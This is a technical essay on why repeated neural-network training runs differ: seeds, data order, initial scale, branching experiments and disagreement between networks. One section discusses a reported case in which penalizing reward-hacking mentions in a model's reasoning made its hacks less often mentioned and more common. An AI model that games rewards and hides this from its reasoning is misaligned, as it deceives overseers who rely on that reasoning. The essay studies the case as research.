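| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test pictures on which two networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Hardware nondeterminism | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| Everything | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

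In the hardware row, two runs with the same seed on hardware in its normal fast mode differed about as much as two runs with different seeds. In this recipe, a seed therefore determines the trained model only if the developer also uses slower, repeatable arithmetic.

Jordan confirmed the result by multiplying one weight by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 epochs, the altered network disagreed with an unaltered copy on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks trained from unrelated seeds. Changing only the first batch, or only the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect. Training is highly sensitive to these changes, but they give nobody control over the result, and the average response to them should be close to zero.

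The amplification has limits. Summers and Dinneen found that a one-bit change altered no test predictions in linear models, which have no hidden layers, but adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the one-bit networks disagreed on 0.30% of pictures and the fully random ones on 0.56%. Short training also gives the differences too little time to grow fully. In Jordan's shorter runs, networks that were identical except for the small alteration disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of pictures, while networks trained from unrelated seeds disagreed on about 8.5%.

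Timing also matters, but the experiments on it are not directly comparable. Jordan found that later changes to a weight had less effect, in line with the fading sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues reported. Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and still got almost the full variability. But Jordan disturbed a run once, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the random choices differ from the 50th pass to the end, which gave the runs many more chances to separate.

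### Which source matters more

Before the one-bit result, several groups had compared the effects of initialization and data order and reached conflicting answers, which Jordan summarizes. Fort and colleagues (2019) found that data order affected predictions less than initialization did when the learning rate was below its best value. Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that fixing the initialization made runs more alike, while fixing the data order made no difference. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) reported that data order mattered more than initialization.

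These findings need not contradict each other. Where amplification is complete, V_init and V_order are both close to zero, so ranking them is not meaningful. Where it is incomplete, as in short or gentle training, either can be larger, possibly depending on the training recipe. The learning rate in the study by Fort and colleagues is plausibly one such factor, since a low rate also preserved the effect of the initial scale in the experiments by Das and colleagues.

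In the best-known crossed experiment, from the same period, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT, or trained it a little further, on four language tasks. In their paper, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, "initialization" refers only to a new final layer with 2,048 weights, or 0.0006% of the model, because everything else started from the pretrained values. They combined each of 25 initializations with each of 25 data orders on three tasks, and 15 with 15 on the fourth, for a total of 2,100 runs.

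On one of the tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation of accuracy was 6.9 percentage points over all runs. It was still 6.6 or 6.7 when one factor was fixed and the other varied, depending on which was fixed. Dodge and colleagues concluded that initialization and data order contribute comparably. Squaring these figures and applying the formula above attributes roughly 85% of the variance to the combination of the two factors, or to randomness that neither seed controlled, and only a small share to either factor alone. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* also found that the two factors contribute comparably to variation in small networks' accuracy on unfamiliar sequences.

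Dodge and colleagues also argue that some seeds are better than others, but their statistical test for this is weaker than it looks because it compares the best-performing of 25 initializations with the worst. Those two would differ noticeably in performance even if all 25 were equally good. After a standard correction for the number of possible pairs, two of the eight reported comparisons remain significant.

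Their more persuasive observation is that one initialization came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the remaining one. Random rankings would produce a record that good less than 1% of the time. The initialization of that last layer probably has some effect of its own in fine-tuning, which lasted only three passes. This fits Jordan's finding that the sources are partly separable when training is short.

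### Pretraining language models

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, and repeating it is expensive. *PolyPythias* lets researchers study how the seed affects this stage without paying for the runs themselves. It covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each and 154 checkpoints per run.

Average performance on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, except that seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model had sudden jumps in loss and ended well below the rest. Individual answers were less consistent. Agreement between seeds, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement were 25%, as with four equally popular options, a score of 0.5 would mean that two models gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Agreement had been higher, about 0.7, near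 step 1,000 of 143,000. The researchers suspect that all the models were giving the same wrong answers at that point.

Changing the seed in these runs changes the contents of the training sequences as well as their order. The training program shuffles whole documents and then joins them into sequences of about 2,000 tokens, so each seed produces sequences that no other run contains. The researchers therefore write "batch composition" instead of "data order". These runs do not test order by Page's strict standard, which requires the same events in a different order.

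To separate the sources, the suite includes six extra runs of the 160-million-weight model. EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, a model page from the research group behind the suite, describes three "data-seed" runs that change only the data order and three "weight-seed" runs that change only the initialization. In August 2026 Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used them to ask which kinds of text move a model towards its final weights at each stage. For a training example with update Δ, part of a batch update Δ_batch, they computed

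influence = 2Δ · (θ_final − θ) − Δ · Δ_batch

where θ is the list of current weights and the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and sums the results. An example scores high if its update points towards the place where the run eventually ends. Literary texts ranked higher early in training and scientific and technical texts ranked higher later. This pattern was highly consistent across the weight-seed runs and somewhat less so across the data-seed runs, so Nishida and colleagues suggested that data order may matter somewhat more than initialization.

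Two months later, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared the earliest checkpoints of these runs and found that the labels were wrong. The released weight-seed runs have the same initial weights and data order as the original model, which makes them reruns of it with some small disturbance. Nishida and colleagues used the public checkpoints, so their comparison most likely shows that reordering the data changes the pattern more than rerunning the same training does, and leaves the effect of initialization untested. Even the conclusion about reordering is uncertain, because they sampled examples from each run's own data stream, and only the reordered runs had different streams.

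The mistake produced a useful experiment. By the end of training, the unintended disturbance in the supposed weight-seed runs had moved the language model's weights about as far from the original model's as a complete reshuffle of the data had. This is what the one-bit result would lead us to expect. However, distance between weights is a crude outcome, and Nishida and colleagues' results suggest that other properties of the reruns stayed closer together.

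Mislabelled training data can also confound a seed comparison. According to EleutherAI's *pythia-14m* page, the model hosted there until 27 February 2026 was trained on a version of the text with duplicates removed. Anyone who downloaded it before then and compared it with the numbered seeds was varying the data as well as the seed.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (November 2026) reports a properly crossed experiment on pretraining. With 43 pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds for each, the pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance in how well models generalized after fine-tuning. The researchers then took the initializations and data orders of ten pretraining seeds and pretrained a model from each of the 90 new combinations.

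Neither the initialization nor the data order alone predicted a seed's success. The correlation between a seed's original score and the average score of its initialization under other data orders was −0.12, and for its data order under other initializations it was 0.02. The best of the ten seeds averaged only 0.15 when its initialization was paired with other data orders and 0.18 when its data order was paired with other initializations, whereas the paper's good seeds never scored below 0.31 in any fine-tuning run. These results are very close to the made-up table of types A to D.

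The grid has only one run per combination of initialization and data order, so a good score could be due to the combination or to something specific to that run, such as hardware noise. Repeating a few combinations would distinguish the two, because if the combination is responsible, training it again would give another good model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) included reruns but measured a different outcome. In that study, two models that shared only the initialization or only the data order were no more alike (a correlation of 0.822 in both cases) than two that shared neither (0.823).

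### What a sample of seeds can establish

If amplification is complete, a seed study can estimate a recipe's spread without separating the sources of randomness, and varying them all at once is safer because it leaves none out by accident.

A small number of runs gives an imprecise estimate, particularly for rare failures. Two of the ten largest *PolyPythias* models went wrong. A researcher who had trained only three of those seeds would have had a 47% chance of missing both failures. Even with all ten, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 3% to 56%.

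More seeds would narrow that interval, but they would not reveal the effect of anything the seed doesn't change. For example, the seed doesn't change the scale at which the initial weights are drawn, so running more seeds could not have revealed the large effect of scale that Das and colleagues found.

Data order has the same limitation, which is easier to overlook because changing the seed does change the order. In practice, though, every shuffle mixes the data thoroughly. If the training set held 100 blue circles and 100 red squares, a random shuffle would put all the circles first about once in 10^59 attempts. Mutlu's paired networks learned the digits in two separate blocks, an order that no shuffle would realistically produce.

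## Varying the settings and intervening during the run

To learn whether a longer warm-up, larger initial weights or a correction at step 1,000 would have produced a different model, a researcher has to make the change and train again. A difference between the two results is not always evidence of path dependence.

### Changing the objective and changing the route

Suppose a developer adds weight decay to the colour-or-shape classifier. In its simplest form, this adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss:

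new loss = old loss + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best network under the new loss may differ from the best network under the old one. If the finished classifier now classifies by shape, perhaps because a shape detector needs smaller weights, the result is consistent with the view that history doesn't matter, because training had a different target. The same applies to adding a reward term in reinforcement learning.

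Warm-up, by contrast, doesn't change the loss function or its minima. The learning rate starts near zero, rises over the first few percent of training, and then follows its usual schedule. If the network ends up with a different rule than it would have without warm-up, the difference comes from the path it took during training. The same reasoning applies to a temporary penalty once the developer has removed it, as in the L1 demonstration under the 2022 post.

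Some settings do both. A gradient step of finite size doesn't follow the slope of the loss exactly. Das and colleagues draw on theory in which finite steps behave approximately like infinitely small steps on a modified loss, equal to the original loss plus a penalty. The form of that penalty depends on the optimizer, and a higher learning rate generally makes it stronger. A run with a permanently higher learning rate therefore has a slightly different target, even though the original loss is unchanged.

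A better test is to check when the two runs differ. If they share the same loss, data and settings from step t onwards, and their final models still differ by more than chance would produce, then something before step t caused the difference. Only this case should be called path dependence. If the runs still differ in some setting at the end of training, the comparison measures dependence on the training recipe and doesn't settle what role history played. The definition in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* covers both cases because it refers to the details of the training process.

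### The Gemini 4 Argon penalty

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, describes a case that is easy to misclassify. In a small training run unrelated to any production model, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

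Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that terms related to hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning over the run, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

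The comparison is good evidence that the model responded to the pressure, although one run of each kind can't rule out chance. But the final figures come from a run whose objective penalized the model for mentioning its hacks, so the drop in mentions shows that the result depends on the training recipe. It would show path dependence only if the drop lasted after the penalty was removed. To test this, Google could continue training from the final checkpoint with the reasoning shielded from the penalty, and see whether the share of hacks the model doesn't mention falls back to the level of the comparison run.

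With the reasoning shielded, a hack that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning would earn the same reward as one it discusses openly. The new objective wouldn't directly favour a return to openness, so the silence might last.

### Initialization memory

The scale of the initial weights is a convenient setting for testing the effect of history, because changing it leaves the loss and all later settings alone. Written out, the initialization memory that Das and colleagues measured is

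memory = max_σ E_s[m(σ, s)] − min_σ E_s[m(σ, s)]

where σ is the scale, m is the test accuracy, and E_s averages over seeds. They draw each initial weight from a normal distribution with variance σ²/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit, and vary σ from 0.1 to 2.5.

The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures. Das and colleagues trained on 40,000, used 10,000 to choose the checkpoint with the lowest loss, and tested on the remaining 10,000. The main experiment trained one network for each combination of the 25 scales, five optimizers, five minibatch sizes and ten seeds, or 6,250 networks in total.

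The gaps already mentioned, 26.5 points for plain gradient descent and 4.3 for Adam, come from runs with minibatches of 128 and a low learning rate. In the same setting, the gap was 4.7 points for AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) and 4.0 for Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts whole weight matrices at once. Some of the gap for Adam, AdamW and Muon is noise, because the highest of 25 averages always exceeds the lowest. Judging by how much Adam's results varied between seeds, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 2 points.

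Under plain gradient descent, the memory was large but the spread between seeds was small. At the scales reported in detail, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.7 points. The reverse happened with minibatches of 16 and a much higher learning rate. Some runs nearly broke down in the first pass through the data, and accuracy at the smallest scale had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across seeds, while the gap between scales stayed small.

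It is tempting to conclude that plain gradient descent remembers its initialization and Adam forgets it. But the memory of plain gradient descent depends heavily on the other settings, as this part of the experiment with minibatches of 128 shows:

| Learning rate | No weight penalty | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 26.5 points | 23.8 | 21.1 | 18.5 |
| 0.01 | 23.8 points | 17.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

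Raising the learning rate alone removes less than 3 points and adding the strongest penalty alone removes 8, but doing both removes nearly everything. Most of the intermediate cells come from a single seed at five scales, but the differences are far larger than the noise.

A tuned recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, mild weight decay, and randomly flipped and cropped images brought the gap to zero. It reached 94.2% at both scales tested, the extremes of 0.1 and 2.5. The gap is the maximum minus the minimum, so testing more scales could raise it but not lower it, and the full formula might give slightly more than zero.

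Whether the initialization still affects the network after training therefore depends on the whole training recipe, and the choice of optimizer alone does not determine it.

### Why some recipes forget

Das and colleagues explain the pattern with a network that has only two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by both. Suppose the correct output equals the input, so any pair with ab = 1 has zero loss. When gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, the quantity

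D = a² − b²

never changes. A run that starts at a = b = 0.5 has D = 0 and ends at a = b = 1. A run that starts at about a = 1.94 and b = 0 has D = 3.75 and ends at a = 2 and b = 0.5. Both networks are perfect and compute the same function, but their weights still reveal where they started.

The memory survives because the loss is the same at (1, 1) and (2, 0.5). A weight penalty breaks this tie because it is smallest when the weights are equal in size, and D then shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Steps of finite size also change D, but only by an amount proportional to the square of the learning rate. The silent hacks might persist for a similar reason, since the restored reward would not depend on what the reasoning mentions.

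This suggests measuring training time in units of accumulated pressure. For K steps with learning rate η and minibatch size B, Das and colleagues use

step-noise clock = K · η² / B

penalty clock = K · η · λ

In the runs with 26.5 points of memory, the step-noise clock reached only 0.0007 after 300 passes through the data. Extending training to 5,000 passes brought it to 0.012, which helps explain why the extra training changed so little. With minibatches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, the clock reached 4.7 in 300 passes, and the memory was 9.7 points, down from 22.8. The penalty clock tracks the memory more closely in the second row of the table. The memory was still 17.4 points when the penalty clock reached 0.94, and 0.9 points when it reached 4.7.

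The derivation covers linear networks, and Das and colleagues treat the clocks as a way to organize their results. The two-weight network is also limited because its memory is confined to the weights, while in the real classifier the initial scale changed the predictions too. The two-weight calculation doesn't explain why larger initial weights led to worse predictions.

### Copying a run

Two runs that differ in initial scale differ from the first step. To find out what a change does later on, a researcher can branch a run:

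1. Train a network to step t and save its complete state, including the optimizer's running averages and the state of the random-number generator.
2. Make two copies and change one thing in one of them.
3. Continue both copies with the same batches, the same random flips and crops, and repeatable arithmetic.
4. Compare the finished networks, then repeat everything with other seeds.

The complete state matters because restarting a copy with empty running averages is a second intervention. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend logging the data order and the optimizer's buffers in a form others can check, so readers know what each copy started with.

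The estimated response, averaged over n seeds, has a standard error of √(2v(1 − r)/n), where v is the variance of the outcome between seeds and r is the correlation between the two copies. If the copies stay similar, r is close to 1 and most of the variation between seeds cancels out. Pairing doesn't reduce the error when the change leads one copy to an unrelated solution, because r is then close to 0. Measuring the effect of an early branch precisely therefore usually takes many seeds, since almost any early change makes the runs diverge.

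The same amplification makes the distance between paired networks hard to interpret. It helps to train a third copy with a single bit of one weight changed. If this copy ends as far from the unchanged copy as the one with the intervention does, the intervention may have had no more effect than any disturbance would.

The choice of what to change, and for how long, depends on the source of path dependence. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest intervening for as long as the source's effects normally last. For momentum, this is one or two half-lives, or about 7 to 14 steps when β is 0.9. For data order, they suggest a full pass through the data. After a boundary such as the start of fine-tuning, they suggest intervening for the first few passes.

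Another option for data order is to swap two short stretches of training, A and B, and leave everything else alone. Both copies go through the same examples, so the swap passes Page's strict test of whether order matters. With one batch in each stretch, the weights after A then B differ from those after B then A by approximately

η² · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where g_A and g_B are the two gradients at the starting weights, and the matrices H_A and H_B give the rate at which each gradient changes as the weights move. Take a network with one weight, starting at 0, and a learning rate of 0.1. Let batch A have gradient θ − 1 and batch B have gradient 3(θ + 1). A then B leads to −0.23, and B then A leads to −0.17. The difference of −0.06 matches the formula.

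Because the difference depends on η², one swap does little by itself, and any large effect on the finished network must come from later amplification. Swapping long stretches while the learning rate is falling changes how much weight each stretch gets as well as their order, because whichever comes first gets larger steps.

### When "no effect" is a finding

Suppose a researcher branches 20 runs to test whether clearing the momentum averages at step 1,000 affects final accuracy. Final accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.25 points between seeds, about what Summers and Dinneen found, and the accuracies of the paired copies are uncorrelated. The average effect is 0.02 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.19.

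The effect is not statistically significant, but the interval extends beyond 0.1 points. If the researcher chose that margin in advance, the result fails the kind of equivalence test that Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend. With 200 pairs and the same average, the interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.07, and the researcher could report that there is no material effect. If the results of the copies in each pair had a correlation of 0.9, 20 pairs would give about as narrow an interval as 200 pairs with uncorrelated results.

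Passing the test supports a claim only about how one change, made at one time, affects average accuracy. Claiming that the individual networks don't depend on the change requires a separate margin for the distance between paired networks, with the one-bit copy as the baseline.

### A tiny push, early and late

Kwok and colleagues used branching to measure how sensitivity changes over a run. They trained a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, copied it at a chosen step, added a small amount of noise to one copy's weights, and continued both copies under identical conditions.

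Their main outcome is the loss barrier. Take the weights of the two finished networks, θ and θ′, and move in a straight line from one to the other. At each point the network is a weighted average of the two. The barrier is the largest amount by which its loss exceeds the same weighted average of the two end losses:

barrier = max over α of [ ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′) ]

where ℓ is the loss on the training data and α runs from 0 to 1. A barrier near zero suggests that the two networks lie in the same valley of the loss. A high barrier means that the straight path between them crosses a ridge.

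A barrier between two networks doesn't by itself show that they behave differently. In the two-weight example, the networks (1, 1) and (−1, −1) behave identically, since both multiply the input by 1. The network halfway between them, (0, 0), always outputs zero, so with an input of 1 and squared error as the loss, the barrier is 1. Between (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), which also behave identically, the barrier is only about 0.016. Kwok and colleagues checked whether their barriers arose because the networks had equivalent hidden units in a different order, a common cause of barriers between networks that behave alike. Reordering the units to match did not lower the barriers, and the networks' internal representations also differed.

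At initialization, noise only 0.01% of the size of the initial weights produced a large barrier by the end of training, and so did changing a single weight. The same perturbations had a much smaller effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large perturbations, 10% of the size of the initial weights, left any barrier. The learning rate was still warming up at the 0.5% point, so smaller steps can't explain the early gain in stability.

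Earlier branching experiments trained the two copies on different random batches from the branch point to the end. That resembles ordinary training more closely, but it mixes the network's sensitivity at step t with the effects of everything that happens later. Kwok and colleagues disturb the run only once, so the effect can be attributed to a particular step.

A longer warm-up, larger minibatches and a wider, shallower network all made training more stable. Even the wide network and the long warm-up together didn't remove the barrier after a perturbation at initialization.

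Adam and weight decay made training less stable in the experiments by Kwok and colleagues, but reduced the effect of a network's initial scale in those by Das and colleagues. Kwok and colleagues test whether two runs end in the same loss valley after a tiny change, while Das and colleagues compare average accuracy across large changes in scale. A training recipe can give the same average accuracy at every initial scale even when each run ends in a different valley. Ranking recipes from low to high path dependence would therefore produce opposite orders under the two measures.

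Starting from a pretrained network usually makes a run far more stable, but more pretraining doesn't always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five language tasks, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. Stability also fell in a similar way when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems. They suspect that the models had fitted their pretraining data too closely. Training seems to make a network steadily more resistant to later changes on its current task, but these results suggest that the resistance may not carry over to the next one.

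### How large was the intervention?

Path dependence sounds more alarming when a small cause has a large effect, so the measure of the cause matters. Kwok and colleagues measure a push by how far it moves the weights, relative to the size of the initial weights. This makes pushes at different times comparable, but pushes of equal size can still have different effects. A push along the gradient of a random batch had more effect than an equally large push in a random direction, except near initialization, where both led to high barriers.

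An intervention can also be measured by the share of training it occupies, which is easier to relate to a developer's costs. The L1 penalty was on for about 100 of at least 5,100 steps, or at most 2%. By this measure, swapping two batches counts as close to 0%. A full reordering of the data could count as 0%, because the training set contains the same examples, or as 100%, because their order changes throughout training.

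Bits measure how selective the intervention is, and one can count them in at least two ways. One way is to measure how unlikely the chosen order is under random shuffling. One shuffle in 10^59 puts all 100 circles before the 100 squares, which gives about 196 bits. The other way is to measure the length of the instruction that specifies the order, and "circles first" takes only a few words.

By contrast, Summers and Dinneen could not control which network their single-bit change produced. A researcher could gain some control by trying 1,000 such changes and keeping the network whose behaviour they liked best. This provides about 10 bits of selection, enough to find an outcome that occurs in one run out of 1,000. Choosing among 1,000 seeds would provide the same amount, so the small size of each change does not indicate unusual control over the outcome.

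No single number is enough to answer the question. The most informative experiments vary the size, which could also reveal the threshold that strand D of the 2022 list predicts.

### When a model produces its own training data

Branching assumes that both copies can train on the same data. In supervised training they can, because the data exists before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so a small change in its behaviour alters what it learns from next. A commenter under the 2022 post expected this feedback to be the main source of safety-relevant path dependence in future systems.

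A simplified model shows how the feedback works. Suppose a share p of the attempts use a certain strategy. The strategy succeeds at rate w₁, and other attempts succeed at rate w₀. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success, p changes by

Δp = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / w̄

where w̄ is the overall success rate. With w₁ = 0.9 and w₀ = 0.6, the odds of using the strategy grow by half in every round. A strategy that starts at 1% of attempts becomes the majority after 12 rounds, and one that starts at one in a million would need 35. At p = 0 it never grows, however good it is.

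In practice, a one-in-a-million chance of trying a strategy can have the same effect as no chance. The strategy has only a 0.1% chance of appearing at all in a round of 1,000 attempts. Two models with nearly identical behaviour could therefore diverge under the same reward because one happened to try the better strategy early on.

The formula is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its association with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on a small artificial model that chooses from a fixed table of actions. The training method, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same prompt. The reward function was the same in every setting, but the trait's initial frequency and its correlation with the rewarded quality varied. Traits spread when they were associated with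 high quality and declined when they were associated with poor quality. A trait that no action displayed could not spread or decline. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives similar dynamics for language models, in which training reinforces the already favoured ways of solving a problem at the expense of the others.

Experience before reinforcement learning therefore limits what the reward can select. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can teach a model which strategies from its pretraining data to use on which problems, and that this sometimes contributes more than improving the strategies themselves. If two models have different pretraining but identical reinforcement learning, a lasting difference in strategy counts as path dependence, with the start of reinforcement learning as step t. The Gemini case also fits this account of selection,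 since 11.2% of hacks were silent from the beginning and a penalty on mentioning hacks could therefore select for silent ones.

An intervention in reinforcement learning can act directly, by changing what training rewards, and indirectly, by changing the model's later attempts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers can test explanations that have mostly been qualitative.

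Adding one more copy to a branching experiment can help separate the two effects. The researcher makes the same change in two copies and leaves a third unchanged. One changed copy learns from its own attempts as usual, and the other learns from recorded attempts by the unchanged copy. If only the first ends up behaving differently from the unchanged copy, feedback through its own data was probably responsible. The separation is imperfect, because the second copy has to learn from attempts it might never have made, and standard training methods need a correction for that mismatch.

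## Outcomes on familiar data: loss and individual predictions

Researchers usually compare repeated runs by their accuracy or loss on a fixed test set. This outcome is easy to confuse with accuracy over the whole distribution, which is a network's accuracy on an endless supply of new pictures from the same source. It is also easy to confuse with agreement, which is how often two networks give the same answer to the same picture.

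Suppose two networks each label 94% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, so each makes 600 mistakes. If they give the same wrong labels to the same pictures, they agree on every picture. If they never make a mistake on the same picture, they disagree on 1,200 pictures. So if we know only that both networks are 94% accurate, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 12% of the pictures.

### Lucky seeds

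In the largest study of this kind, Jordan trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 passes through the data, with 60,000 runs at each length. After 64 passes, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points, and some runs exceeded 95%.

To test whether those seeds had produced better networks, Jordan divided the test set into two halves of 5,000 pictures. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, although the spread between runs implies that they were roughly 0.27 points ahead on the half used to select them. The best run on the first half was not above average on the second. A developer who trained many times and kept the highest-scoring run would mostly be fitting the seed to the test set.

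When training lasted only four passes, however, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, so some of the networks really were better.

### Independent errors

Jordan explains the pattern by supposing that a network's mistakes on different pictures are independent. Let ε_i be the share of runs that get picture i wrong. Some pictures are easy and have an ε_i near 0, while others are close to a coin toss. If a mistake on one picture doesn't make a mistake on any other more or less likely, the variance of the error rate on n test pictures is

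Var(test error) = (1/n²) · Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

Pictures that every run classifies correctly, or every run classifies incorrectly, add nothing to the sum. For the 64-pass runs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with the observed 0.149. If all pictures were equally hard, it would predict about 0.23. For the four-pass runs, the formula predicts 0.22 points, far below the observed 0.56, because mistakes in those networks tended to occur together.

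Of the 60,000 fully trained networks, 36.2% labelled test picture 776 correctly and 60.7% labelled picture 796 correctly. If the two events were independent, 21.97% of networks would be expected to get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%, which is within sampling error. Of the nearly 50 million pairs of test pictures, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

This check on pairs can detect differences that comparing accuracies would miss. If half the networks always failed on one set of 100 pictures and the other half always failed on a different set of 100, all the networks could have the same accuracy, but 19,900 pairs of pictures would deviate from independence by 25 points. Jordan's result rules out such a division for CIFAR-10, at least on familiar pictures. The check could still miss a distinct kind of network that made up less than about 2% of runs.

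### From the test set to the distribution

If errors are nearly independent, the luck averages out over a large enough supply of pictures. The variance in accuracy over the whole distribution can therefore be much smaller than the variance on the test set. Jordan estimates it by subtracting the part that independent errors would produce:

Var(true error) ≈ n/(n − 1) · [ Var(test error) − (1/n²) · Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i) ]

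For the 64-pass runs, this gives a standard deviation of 0.033 points, about 4.5 times smaller than on the test set (about 20 times smaller in variance). If accuracies follow a bell curve, two runs differ on average by about 0.17 points on the test set but by about 0.04 points in true accuracy. Jordan found a similar result for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Their standard deviation was 0.118 points on the test set and an estimated 0.034 points over the distribution.

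The variance in true accuracy equals the average covariance between mistakes on two randomly chosen pictures, so a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points corresponds to an average covariance of about 10^−7. No single pair of pictures could reveal a covariance that small, so the estimate needs a very large number of runs.

True accuracy varies little between runs only under some training recipes. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the standard deviation on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but it raised the estimated variance over the distribution fivefold. Fine-tuning can be much less stable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Choosing the best of several seeds, as Dodge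 and colleagues did, therefore makes sense for the larger model but gains little for the smaller one. Accuracy also varies more between runs when the test pictures come from a different source than the training data.

### Why networks disagree about as often as they err

Networks with nearly the same true accuracy can give different answers on the same inputs. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different seeds. If both networks in a pair have an error rate of ε, they can disagree on any fraction of inputs from 0 to 2ε. In most of their experiments, the fraction was close to ε.

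They trace this to calibration across runs. A recipe is calibrated in this sense if, among the pictures that 30% of its runs classify as cats, 30% are cats, and the same holds for every other percentage and class.

The proof is short when there are two classes. Take all the blurry pictures that a share q of runs call circles, the rest calling them squares. Two runs disagree about such a picture with probability 2q(1 − q). Calibration implies that a share q of these pictures really are circles, and a run gets those wrong with probability 1 − q. The remaining 1 − q are squares, which a run gets wrong with probability q. The error rate is therefore

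q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

which equals the disagreement. With q = 0.7, both are 42%. Because the two are equal for every value of q, they are equal over the whole distribution.

The equality applies to averages and can fail badly for a single picture. If every run gives a picture the same wrong label, the error rate for that picture is 100% and the disagreement is zero. The theorem also does not explain why trained networks should be calibrated, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

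Calibration also accounts for most of the luck on the test set. For two classes, Jordan proves that a calibrated recipe has an expected test-set variance of

ε/(2n) + (1 − 1/n) · Var(true error)

With 6% error, 10,000 test pictures and no variance in true error, the standard deviation is 0.17 percentage points. Jordan tested the formula, without its small second term, on 511 two-class tasks made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. The predictions closely matched the observed spreads (R² = 0.996). A developer can therefore estimate this kind of noise from one run's error rate if the recipe is calibrated and its true accuracy is stable across runs.

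### How far the equality extends

If disagreement usually tracks error, comparing two recipes by raw disagreement mostly shows which one is more accurate. Dividing disagreement by error gives a fairer comparison. The ratio ranges from 0 to 2. With two classes, a ratio of 1 means two runs share half their mistakes, and a lower ratio means they share more.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the pretrained language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The table compares their results on two of these tasks with results from image classifiers.

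| Runs compared | Error | Disagreement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 with 10,000 training pictures, different initializations | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.91 |
| The same, different data orders | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.90 |
| Zhou and colleagues, does a sentence answer a question? | 5.5% | 3.2% | 0.58 |
| The same, yes/no questions about a passage | 15.0% | 5.2% | 0.35 |
| Mutlu, handwritten digits learned in opposite orders | 1.5% | 2.7% | 1.88 |

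On the yes/no questions, two fine-tuned models shared about 83% of their mistakes. Estimating the error rate from their disagreement would have given 5%, but the true rate was 15%. The shared mistakes may come from the common pretrained weights, or from questions whose official answer is doubtful. Shared pretraining doesn't always have this effect, since Jiang and colleagues found that pretrained image classifiers often had a disagreement rate close to their error rate.

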